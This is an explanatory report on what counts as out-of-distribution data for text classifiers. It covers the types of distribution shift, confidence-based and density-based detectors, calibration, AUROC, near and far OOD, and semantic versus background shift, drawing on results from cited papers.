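# What counts as out-of-distribution data for a text classifier

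## What "out-of-distribution" means for a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort support tickets by topic or mark reviews as positive or negative. Developers fit a model to texts that people have labelled, then run it on unlabelled texts. These new texts are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The classifier's score on held-out test data is a fair guide to how well it will do on ID texts, but may be no guide to how well it will do on OOD texts.

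Most of the difficulty comes from the word "differs", which researchers use for several separate kinds of change. Some of these can leave a classifier's performance almost unaffected.

### The joint distribution and its factors

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a data distribution as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over a space of inputs and a space of labels. For a film-review classifier, one draw from P(X,Y) is a review together with its label, "positive" or "negative". The training set is a sample of such pairs. Training chooses a function f from texts to labels so that it makes few errors on this sample. Training hardly constrains what f does with texts that P(X,Y) almost never yields.

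The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how often each text turns up, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given text. P(Y) gives the proportions of the classes, and P(X|Y) describes the texts within each class. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three classic shifts by letting one factor change while its partner stays fixed:

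- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. In the pure case P(X) does not.

Accounting for a novel class requires changing the label space. Lang and colleagues number the training classes 1 to K and say the test data can include one more class, K+1, which contains every category absent from the training data. The classifier must sort examples of the known classes correctly and assign everything else to K+1.

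The names for these shifts are inconsistent. A chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009) calls label shift "prior probability shift", and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) adds the names "target shift" for label shift and "population drift" for covariate shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues offered *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), but the confusion persisted. A broad review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is concept shift in the terms above.

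### One classifier, four changes

Take a sentiment classifier whose training data are film reviews, half of them positive.

Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews. "Prose" and "chapter" become common and "soundtrack" becomes rare, so P(X) has changed. If praise for a book would also count as praise in a film review, P(Y|X) stays the same and this is covariate shift. That assumption can fail. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. The paper acknowledges in a note that a change of domain often changes the labels too, but it still counts such cases as covariate shift if the task stays the same. That rule is sensible for sorting papers, but anyone who deploys a classifier has to check whether P(Y|X) has changed.

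In the next example, 80% of a month's film reviews are positive. The positive reviews look just like those in training, but there are more of them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) leaves such label shift aside, roughly because reweighting the classes doesn't change which inputs can occur. Label shift can still change the best guess, though. For example, satisfied and dissatisfied viewers might be equally likely to write a particular lukewarm review. In training, that review was positive half the time. In the new month, Bayes' rule gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), so the same text is positive four times in five.

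Now suppose "sick" was a complaint in the training reviews but has since become praise. "The final fight is sick" is the same text as before, but its correct label is now the opposite. This is concept shift, and you couldn't detect it from the texts alone.

Comparing P(Y|X) before and after a shift requires the same text to occur on both sides. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definition breaks down where the two sets of inputs don't overlap. This is normal for long texts, because two collections of reviews rarely share a review word for word. That paper and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) match old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, which is roughly the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement, and compare the label probabilities within each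 matched pair.

Finally, in the novel class case, the classifier receives recipes and bug reports. Neither "positive" nor "negative" is right for them, but f returns one of these labels because it has no other possible outputs.

The type of shift is rarely obvious from real data. If the share of "positive" outputs jumps from 50% to 80%, the reviewers may be happier, or the texts may have changed in a way that causes the classifier to mislabel them. More generally, Tasche (2023) states that many joint distributions have exactly the same P(X), so they cannot be distinguished using unlabelled texts alone. Distinguishing them requires assuming a type of shift or labelling a fresh sample.

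### Which of these changes count as OOD

Definitions in the literature disagree on this. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distributions differ. *Explanation Shift* (2023) requires a difference in P(X). Lang and colleagues recognise shifts that leave the label space alone but concentrate on detecting new classes. Applied to the four changes, the three criteria come apart:

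| Change | P(X,Y) differs | P(X) differs | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | yes | yes | no |
| 80% positive reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Same texts, one word reversed | yes | no | no |
| Recipes and bug reports | yes | yes | yes |

The reversed word is arguably the nastiest of the four, since the classifier will be wrong and show no sign of it, and a definition by P(X) doesn't count it as OOD at all. The 80% month makes a different point. P(X) has changed there, yet no single review is out of place, because the difference exists only at the level of the collection. (A further scheme, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), separates semantic shift from background shift according to whether the changed features help to determine the label.)

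### Detection and generalisation

A classifier can handle OOD texts well by flagging them, which is called OOD detection, or by classifying them correctly despite the difference, which is called OOD generalisation. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reasoning that a model should generalise whenever it can and detect texts that belong to no known class.

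One of their experiments shows that a classifier can label OOD text correctly. They trained classifiers on IMDb, a set of full-length film reviews by amateurs, and tested them on SST-2, a set of short reviews by experts. RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large body of general text, scored 94.3% on IMDb and 91.0% on SST-2. An LSTM, an older type of network, used here with word2vec word vectors, fell from 89.9% to 63.7%. The texts were equally OOD for both models, so the size of the shift alone did not determine how far the scores fell. The models date from 2020 or earlier, but the point doesn't depend on their age.

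A detector that flagged every SST-2 review would have done its job perfectly, and would have discarded about 91 correct labels in every hundred.

The two goals can also conflict in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outlier images. Detection improved on most of their new-class benchmarks, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images dropped by over 10%. They conclude that developers have to choose between the two goals. That seems right for covariate shift, because there is little reason to flag book reviews as out-of-distribution if the classifier handles them well.

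### Confidence scores and calibration

Most simple detectors use the classifier's own confidence. A neural classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts raw scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the larger of the two, 0.88. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a detection score, with a lower MSP indicating that the text is more likely to be OOD. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

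Predictive entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

The entropy of the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 is about 0.53 bits. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one class and, with two classes, 1 bit when they are equally likely. With only two classes, MSP and entropy always rank texts in the same order. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure closely related to entropy and found that its results closely tracked those of MSP.

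Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, with no share for "none of these". A sentiment classifier given a recipe still splits the probability between "positive" and "negative", and can give most of it to one of them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier calibrated if about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if a classifier gets 40 of 50 predictions right at confidence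 0.9 and 30 of 50 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports newer families of image classifiers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

Calibration is defined over draws from a particular distribution P(X,Y), so a classifier that is well calibrated on film reviews may still be poorly calibrated on tweets. Even good calibration on two datasets doesn't mean that the classifier's confidence can tell them apart. If a classifier reports 0.9 on every film review and every book review and is right 90% of the time on both, it is perfectly calibrated on each set, but its confidence can't show which set a review came from. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists accuracy on OOD data,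 detection of OOD data and calibration error on OOD data as separate measures.

### AUROC by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard score for a detector. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD text as more unusual than a random ID text. If the detector treats lower confidence as more unusual, AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one OOD and one ID text in which the OOD text has the lower confidence. Suppose three ID texts have confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two OOD texts have 0.70 and 0.40. The OOD text has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

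| | OOD 0.70 | OOD 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| ID 0.95 | right order | right order |
| ID 0.80 | right order | right order |
| ID 0.60 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that ranks examples at random gets 0.5, and one that usually ranks them backwards scores lower. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier for SST-2 scored 0.17 against newsgroup posts because it usually assigned higher confidence to the posts than to film reviews. RoBERTa scored 0.90 on the same comparison.

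A detector needs a threshold when it is used, even though AUROC is computed without one. In the example above, a threshold of 0.75 catches both OOD texts but wrongly flags the ID text at 0.60. A threshold of 0.50 flags no ID texts but misses the OOD text at 0.70. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare OOD texts are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. If a detector catches 90% of OOD texts and wrongly flags 10% of ID texts, and 10 texts in 1,000 are OOD, it will flag 9 OOD texts and 99 ID texts.

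For that reason many papers also report FPR@95, the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts. Random guessing would accept 95% of them. Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, a pre-trained language model, that had been trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its ID accuracy was 96.3%, but every confidence-based score they tried had an FPR@95 above 95% on the SNLI dataset and above 92% on QNLI, about the same as random guessing.

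They argue that confidence measures uncertainty about which known label fits, which differs from uncertainty about where the text came from. An ambiguous film review, for example, gets low confidence even though it is in-distribution. The argument is convincing, but SNLI is an odd example to support it. SNLI poses the same task as MultiNLI with the same three labels, so high confidence there may just accompany correct answers. That confidence is a failure only if someone wanted the SNLI texts flagged.

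### Out of which distribution, and in what respect

Calling a text OOD requires specifying a reference distribution and how the text differs from it. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) specifies both. Its reference is a set of film reviews, and its OOD test set consists of 4,750 social-media posts that differ from the reviews in topic, style and length. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) instead explicitly assumes that its two benchmark datasets are OOD for the models it tests. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls such cases "assumed shift", and a common reason for them is that researchers have no access to the training data. With a pre-trained model, even the choice of reference corpus is open, because a tweet may differ from the labelled film reviews but resemble text in the pre-training data.

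## Why the line is harder to draw for text than for images

Some methods for detecting OOD text come from research on images, where OOD data is easy to get. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image detectors, describes the common practice of taking a whole dataset as ID and collecting other datasets that share none of its categories as OOD. Researchers train a classifier on the first dataset and test the detector on the others. A standard pair is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Anyone can see that a boot is not a digit, so a detector that accepts a boot as ID has clearly made a mistake.

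### Near and far OOD

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call the choice of an outlier dataset for testing a detector "a subjective design choice" because what counts as OOD depends on the task. They therefore distinguish near OOD, where the ID and OOD distributions are meaningfully similar, from far OOD, where the two are unrelated. A medical system faces near OOD when a patient has an unusual combination of diseases, and far OOD when its sensor breaks. They expect near OOD to be more common in practice.

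They also propose a way to measure nearness, the confusion log probability (CLP). Train several classifiers on the ID and OOD data together, using the labels of both. Then show them fresh OOD images and add up the probability that they give to the ID classes:

CLP = log( (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈C} c_k(x) )

Here D is the set of OOD test images, C is the set of ID classes, and c_k(x) is the classifiers' average probability that image x belongs to class k. A higher CLP means nearer OOD. One of the paper's ID datasets is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Against it, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees have a CLP of −5.34. With natural logarithms, these correspond to probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%. The difference makes sense because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs but nothing like a tree.

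Out-of-distribution data was harder to detect when it was nearer to the in-distribution data. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on photographs of house numbers and 0.929 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 other classes that range from near to far. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, a near pair, its AUROC was only 0.783.

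CLP works only if the OOD data add new classes, which is a problem for text. Suppose the ID data are film reviews and the OOD data are book reviews, both labelled "positive" or "negative". Every label is then an ID label, so the probabilities add up to 1 for every text, and CLP is log 1 = 0, its highest possible value, whatever the texts contain. Book reviews, hotel reviews and angry tweets would all be rated equally near to the film reviews. You could relabel the data by source ("positive, book"), but you would then be measuring something else, namely how easily a classifier can tell the sources apart.

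### Why near and far don't carry over easily

*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) calls the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data "somewhat arbitrary and hard to apply in a language context". According to the paper, OOD text could be in another language or dialect, by another group of authors or speakers, or in a new genre. The paper adds that it is often hard to tell whether a shift is occurring, let alone which kind.

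Suppose a classifier trained on Danish news is given a Danish tweet and a Norwegian news article. The tweet is in the same language as the training data, and the article is in the same genre. We can't say which is more "meaningfully similar" to the training data until we decide whether language or genre matters more.

This is a good argument against a single scale from near to far, but it isn't specific to language. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, it's unclear whether a cartoon of a dog is nearer than a photograph of a wolf, and image researchers disagree about such things too. *OpenOOD* uses "near" for datasets that differ only in their classes and "far" for those that also differ visibly in style. It therefore classes Fashion-MNIST as near OOD for MNIST, because the two have a similar background style. Ulmer and colleagues give the same pair as an example of datasets that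 are "convincingly different".

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) changed the rule again in the next version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*. For small image datasets, they sorted the OOD sets into near and far by content. For ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, they found near and far "hard or ambiguous" to define by meaning, so they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This makes near OOD harder than far OOD on ImageNet by construction. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) did slightly better on near OOD (0.803) than on far OOD (0.778).

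### Three pairs of text datasets

Rather than sort texts into near and far, Ulmer and colleagues chose OOD test sets that they considered different in nature from the training data, and backed the choice with a statistical check. They used one pair of datasets in each of three languages:

| Language and task | ID texts | OOD texts | Number of ID / OOD texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sorting voice commands by intent | commands with a known intent | commands outside every known intent | 15,000 / 1,000 | 0.80–0.92 |
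| Danish, finding names | news | tweets | 4,382 / 109 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Finnish, labelling parts of speech | sentences from a treebank (a grammatically annotated collection) | hospital records, online forums, tweets, poetry | 12,217 / 2,122 | 0.51–0.67 |

The ranges cover five models for English and eight for each of the other languages. They are somewhat optimistic, because each model's score comes from whichever uncertainty measure worked best for it. The models are LSTMs and versions of BERT, a pre-trained network from 2018, so the scores are now dated.

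We can't conclude that the English OOD commands lie furthest from their training data and the Finnish texts nearest, because too much else differs between the pairs. The English models give one label to a whole command, while the Danish and Finnish models label every word. Ulmer and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each sentence, which can hide the effect of a few strange words in a tweet.

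The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of pair. On the Danish data, a plain LSTM scored 0.50, which is chance, while all three BERT-based models scored 0.86. One of those three averaged only 22% accuracy on the ID news, so it could apparently detect tweets despite classifying the news poorly. The Danish scores are based on only 109 tweets.

OOD texts also differ in whether any of the known labels fits them. The out-of-scope English commands match none of the known intents, but the Finnish texts can still be labeled correctly, since a noun in a poem is still a noun. The two most accurate Finnish models got 87% of words right on ID text and 81% on OOD text, but they were bad at detecting which texts were OOD, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.61.

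Ulmer and colleagues, citing *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, suggest that the English OOD texts were easier to detect because they belong to new classes. That's plausible, but three dataset pairs that differ in language, task and size can't establish it. The results do show that you can predict very little about how a detector will do on a test set from the label "OOD" alone.

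### What might make text different

One possible reason is that texts from different sources share most of their words. For example, ten of the twelve words in "The film was far too long and I left before the end" also occur in "The book was far too long and I gave up before the end".

Image datasets often differ from one another in much cruder ways than text datasets do. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a score from only the averages and spreads of features in a network's first layer, which mostly reflect visual style. The score separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 0.999, and from each of the other five datasets they tried with at least 0.998, so a detector can pass this test without recognizing digits.

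The line is harder to draw for text mainly because different sources can share entire texts. "Far too long" is a complete review of a film or of a book, whereas no picture is an ordinary example of both a 7 and a boot. Shared words can't fully explain the difficulty, because grey pictures also share the same range of pixel values.

Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if, for any share δ below 1, some region of inputs and labels holds more than δ of the OOD distribution and practically none of the ID distribution. This essentially means that the two distributions must not overlap. Suppose the ID distribution is film reviews, and 5% of book reviews are short texts that film reviewers also write, with the same labels. Any region that holds 96% of the book reviews must include some of these shared texts, so it also holds some of the film-review distribution. By this definition,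 the book reviews aren't OOD. The text example that Zhang and colleagues give, a sentence that has nothing to do with films, is the easy case. Longer reviews overlap less, because two long reviews are almost never identical.

Texts also vary in many respects at once. A tweet differs from a news article in length, audience and spelling, and often in topic and date. If a detector flags the tweet, you don't know which difference triggered it. Images have this problem as well. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates changes of category from all other changes. A driving system that encounters its first bicycle faces a new category, while one that goes out at night for the first time faces familiar categories in unfamiliar lighting. The paper notes that OOD benchmarks don't specify which type of shift they test.

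Images and text can both vary in several ways at once, but researchers can more easily change one thing about an image and leave the rest alone. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity, and a blurred picture of a dog still shows the same dog. You can add typing errors to a text in much the same way. But you can't gradually turn a news article into a tweet, because the tweet has no room for most of the article's content.

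Many text classification tasks have labels broad enough to fit almost any text. Any sentence has parts of speech, and almost any opinion is positive or negative, so a tweet or a poem rarely falls outside the label set. An image of a boot, by contrast, fits none of the ten labels of a digit classifier. The breadth of the labels depends on the task, not the medium. A banking assistant gets plenty of requests that match none of its intents, such as a question about the capital of Peru, while a classifier that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor will hardly ever see one that is neither.

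Changing one word can move a text into an unknown class. A restaurant's booking system that handles "book a table for two" may receive "book a flight for two", which is nearly the same string of words but out of scope. A one-word change can also reverse a text's label without making it OOD. "I would recommend it" and "I would not recommend it" have opposite labels, but both are ordinary in film reviews.

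Lang and colleagues list the discreteness of text among its differences from images. Researchers can make good OOD examples by replacing phrases in ID texts and filtering the results carefully, whereas adding noise to pixels has had limited success. Images can also fall just outside the training distribution. Winkens and colleagues trained a network on automobiles and trucks, and it failed to detect pickup trucks and buses as new classes.

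The survey's other two differences are complex output and context. Complex output matters for systems that write translations or summaries, where an early error can spread through the rest of the text, but not much for a classifier that picks one label. Context matters for classifiers because a reply like "yes, the second one" could be in scope or not, depending on the question. In STAR, a dataset of multi-turn dialogues, annotators marked individual turns as out of scope. Most image models take one picture at a time, so context is seldom a problem for them.

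### The same trouble in images

The image convention is also less reliable than the boot and the 7 suggest. A test set can easily avoid ten digits, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover a good part of what people photograph. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. Of the images they could classify, 59.5% in the Places set and 57.0% in the Species set contained an object from an ImageNet class. Only two of the sets were below 5%.

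Sometimes a whole category in an out-of-distribution image dataset overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other cases, only some of the pictures in a category overlap. For example, many pictures in the "striped" category of a texture dataset show zebras, which are also an ImageNet class.

These errors lower the scores of good classifiers. One image shows a flying fox, which is a new class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and was marked wrong for accepting an OOD image, while a weaker network was marked correct because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector appeared to accept wrongly did contain ID objects.

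Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner set of 5,879 images and checked every one themselves. Part of the work was deciding what words mean, for which they had to consult dictionaries and Wikipedia. For instance, they excluded photographs of Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class includes the keyword "orangutan", even though its Latin name refers only to the Bornean species.

Text datasets can contain the same errors. Lang and colleagues describe three ways to get OOD texts: have people annotate them, hold out some classes of a dataset, or borrow another corpus. Borrowing is the risky one, because newsgroup posts used as OOD data for a film-review classifier may include a post that praises a film, which is the same kind of error as the zebra.

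Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar object that looks unfamiliar, and no amount of checking will settle that. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) finds that some image studies treat all such pictures as ID, others treat them all as OOD, and more recent ones split them according to their own definitions. Even Zhang and colleagues seem inconsistent. Their benchmark counts pictures of known classes in a new style as ID, but their formal definition would arguably make a cartoon dog OOD, because it would almost never appear among photographs.

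Yang and colleagues show how much a detector's measured performance can depend on whether a new style counts as OOD. In what they call full-spectrum OOD detection, a detector must flag new classes but accept known classes in a new style. They trained a network on MNIST and used MSP to detect Fashion-MNIST. With only MNIST digits as ID test data, the AUROC was 0.994. When they also counted digits from two other datasets as ID, including photographed house numbers, the AUROC fell to 0.397 on the same clothing images. MSP now usually ranked the clothing as less unusual than the digits, because 78% of the digits came from the new sources.

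Their medical example is closer to the situation with text. The classifier detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region. X-rays from two other sources count as ID because the diagnosis is the same, but CT scans count as OOD. MSP had an AUROC of 0.11, meaning it almost always rated the CT scans as more normal than the X-rays. The benchmark's line is debatable, since the CT scans also come from COVID-19 cases. Deciding whether a different scanner makes an image OOD is much like deciding whether a different genre makes a text OOD.

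### Kind or degree

The difference between text and images is one of degree, and the line is easier to draw for some text problems than for some image problems. CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, has 150 known intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that crowd workers annotated. The workers could check whether each request matched an intent on the list. With X-rays from another hospital, there is nothing comparable to check until someone decides whether the hospital matters.

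Bitterwolf and colleagues asked whether a picture contains one of 1,000 kinds of object, and they found at most 6.7% of the images in any sample unclear. Whether a tweet is too different from the news is a less clear question, because the difference could be in spelling, topic or who wrote it. Text classifiers face such cases frequently, because their labels often apply to text from any source and the sources overlap. Image researchers can more often avoid the problem by choosing a dataset of objects, such as boots, that fit none of the classifier's labels.

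## Semantic shift and background shift

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He divide a text's features into semantic features, which determine the label, and background features, which don't. They classify OOD texts by which of the two has changed more. The change from film reviews on IMDb to book reviews on GoodReads is a background shift, because "best" and "beautifully" still express praise but "movie" is replaced by "book". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because it belongs to a class that was not in the system's training data.

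Some papers use "semantic" and "background" differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" to mean a change in the relation between texts and labels, which is concept shift. The 2025 survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* uses "background" for the class that collects texts of unknown classes, so its "background samples" are cases of semantic shift as this report uses the term.

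### From bacteria to text

The division between semantic and background shift goes back to *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Ren, Liu and colleagues wanted to identify bacteria from short stretches of their genomes and to flag bacteria of unknown classes. They trained an LSTM to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, which let them compute a probability for any new sequence. A low probability was only a weak sign of an unknown class, with an AUROC of 0.626. The probability depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, a crude statistic that ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

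The same problem occurred with images. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher probabilities to MNIST digits than to clothing (AUROC 0.091), because the digits have more empty pixels, which are easy to predict.

Ren and colleagues therefore assume that each position in an input comes from either a background process or a semantic one. Nobody observes which. If the two parts are independent, the probability of the input is a product:

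p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

To remove the background, they train a second model on copies of the training data with random letters changed. The changes destroy the meaningful patterns and leave the overall statistics roughly intact. The detection score is the log of the ratio between the two models:

LLR(x) = log [ p_θ(x) / p_θ₀(x) ] ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)

Here θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ is the background model. The background terms cancel if both models give the background the same probability, and *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) highlights this requirement when discussing the method. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996 on images and from 0.626 to 0.755 on genomes. Ren and colleagues suggest that in text, frequent function words ("stop words") are the background and the remaining words are semantic, but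 they ran no experiment on text.

They also count an input as OOD only if it belongs to a new class, and they treat background as a nuisance that makes new classes hard to detect. Arora and colleagues keep the distinction between class and background but count a change in background alone as OOD too. A detector that ignores background is therefore correct under the first definition but misses some OOD inputs under the second.

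### The notation and what it assumes

Let φ(x) be any numerical representation of a text x. Arora and colleagues make four assumptions about it:

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) · p(φ_b(x))

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)) for every label y

p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x)) for every label y

The first line splits the representation into non-overlapping semantic and background parts, and the second makes them independent. The background part has the same distribution in every class (third line), while the semantic part's distribution varies by class (fourth line). For example, "cinema" is a background feature if it occurs in 10% of both positive and negative reviews, and "dull" is a semantic feature if it occurs in 1% of positive reviews and 8% of negative ones.

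The label y appears in the last two lines, so the same word can be on different sides of the split in different tasks. Suppose a news site has two classifiers, both trained on articles about politics, business and technology. One classifies articles by topic, and the other classifies them as favourable or critical. The site then starts a sports page, and its first article begins: "A brilliant save by the goalkeeper rescued a dull match."

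| | Topic classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "save", "goalkeeper", "match" | semantic | background |
| "brilliant", "dull" | background | semantic |
| Is one of the known labels right? | no | yes |
| Kind of shift | semantic | background |

The topic classifier should flag the article, since every topic it can assign is wrong. The sentiment classifier probably shouldn't, since "brilliant" and "dull" have the same meaning as in the training data.

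The answer also depends on the label set, even if the task is still to sort by topic. If the developers add sports articles and a "sport" label to the training data, the article is ID. If they replace the topics with two broad labels, "news" and "advertisement", the article has a correct label and differs from the training data only in background. The out-of-scope queries in CLINC150, the voice-assistant dataset, are out of scope only because they match none of its 150 intents. If a developer adds an intent for one of these queries, with training examples, queries of that kind are no longer a semantic shift.

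The split between semantic and background features also depends on chance correlations in the training sample. If 80% of the politics articles are critical and 80% of the business articles are favourable, the word "minister" predicts the sentiment label. It is therefore a semantic feature of the sentiment classifier under the equations, although the developers would call the correlation a coincidence.

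### Two families of detector

Arora and colleagues compared one simple detector from each of two families.

The first uses the classifier's confidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the labelled ID texts, which means that they continued the training of the pre-trained network on these texts. For each new text they took the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and treated a low value as a sign of OOD. In theory, this score can't react to the background at all:

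p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b(x) | y) · p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y)

The first step applies Bayes' rule. In the second, the background factor cancels because it is the same for every label. The derivation also assumes that the two parts are independent within each class as well as overall. A phrase like "it doesn't run" can violate this assumption, since its sentiment depends on whether the product is software or mascara.

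The second family estimates how probable the text is. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), on the ID texts without their labels. Then they averaged the log probabilities that it gave to the tokens of a new text:

s(x) = exp( (1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

Here T is the number of tokens. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and s is its cube root, about 0.22. The perplexity is 1/s, or about 4.6, and high perplexity marks a text as OOD. Without the averaging, long texts would nearly always look OOD, because each additional token makes the product smaller. Every token affects this score, whether or not it is related to the label.

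The first test of both ideas used artificial data, where the true probabilities are known. The ID data were two clouds of points, one for each class, which differed only in their semantic features. Confidence generally did better than density when the semantic features changed. It could not detect background shift of any size, because the ideal classifier gives background features a weight of zero, so density did better on that kind of shift. Density was probably weaker on semantic shift because only 40 of the 200 features in that test were semantic, and chance variation in the other 160 could obscure the change.

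### Results on real text

The real data were 14 pairs of English datasets. Arora and colleagues left out pairs from different tasks, such as film reviews and questions, because users usually know what a system is for. For semantic shift, they held out classes from a HuffPost news dataset and from DBPedia, which has Wikipedia texts in 14 classes. For background shift, they kept the task and changed the source, using three sets of reviews (SST-2, IMDb and Yelp, which covers businesses) and three sets of sentence pairs (SNLI, MNLI and RTE). The table shows both semantic pairs and five of the twelve background pairs.

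| Shift | ID data | OOD data | AUROC, density | AUROC, confidence | Accuracy, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Background | IMDb | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.5% → 95.4% |
| Background | Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 98.2% → 88.9% |
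| Background | SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% → 67.5% |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8% → 76.5% |

Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and density did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but confidence also improved more than density in a controlled experiment that moved more and more news classes from ID to OOD. Another experiment added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD ones. Density improved as the added text got longer.

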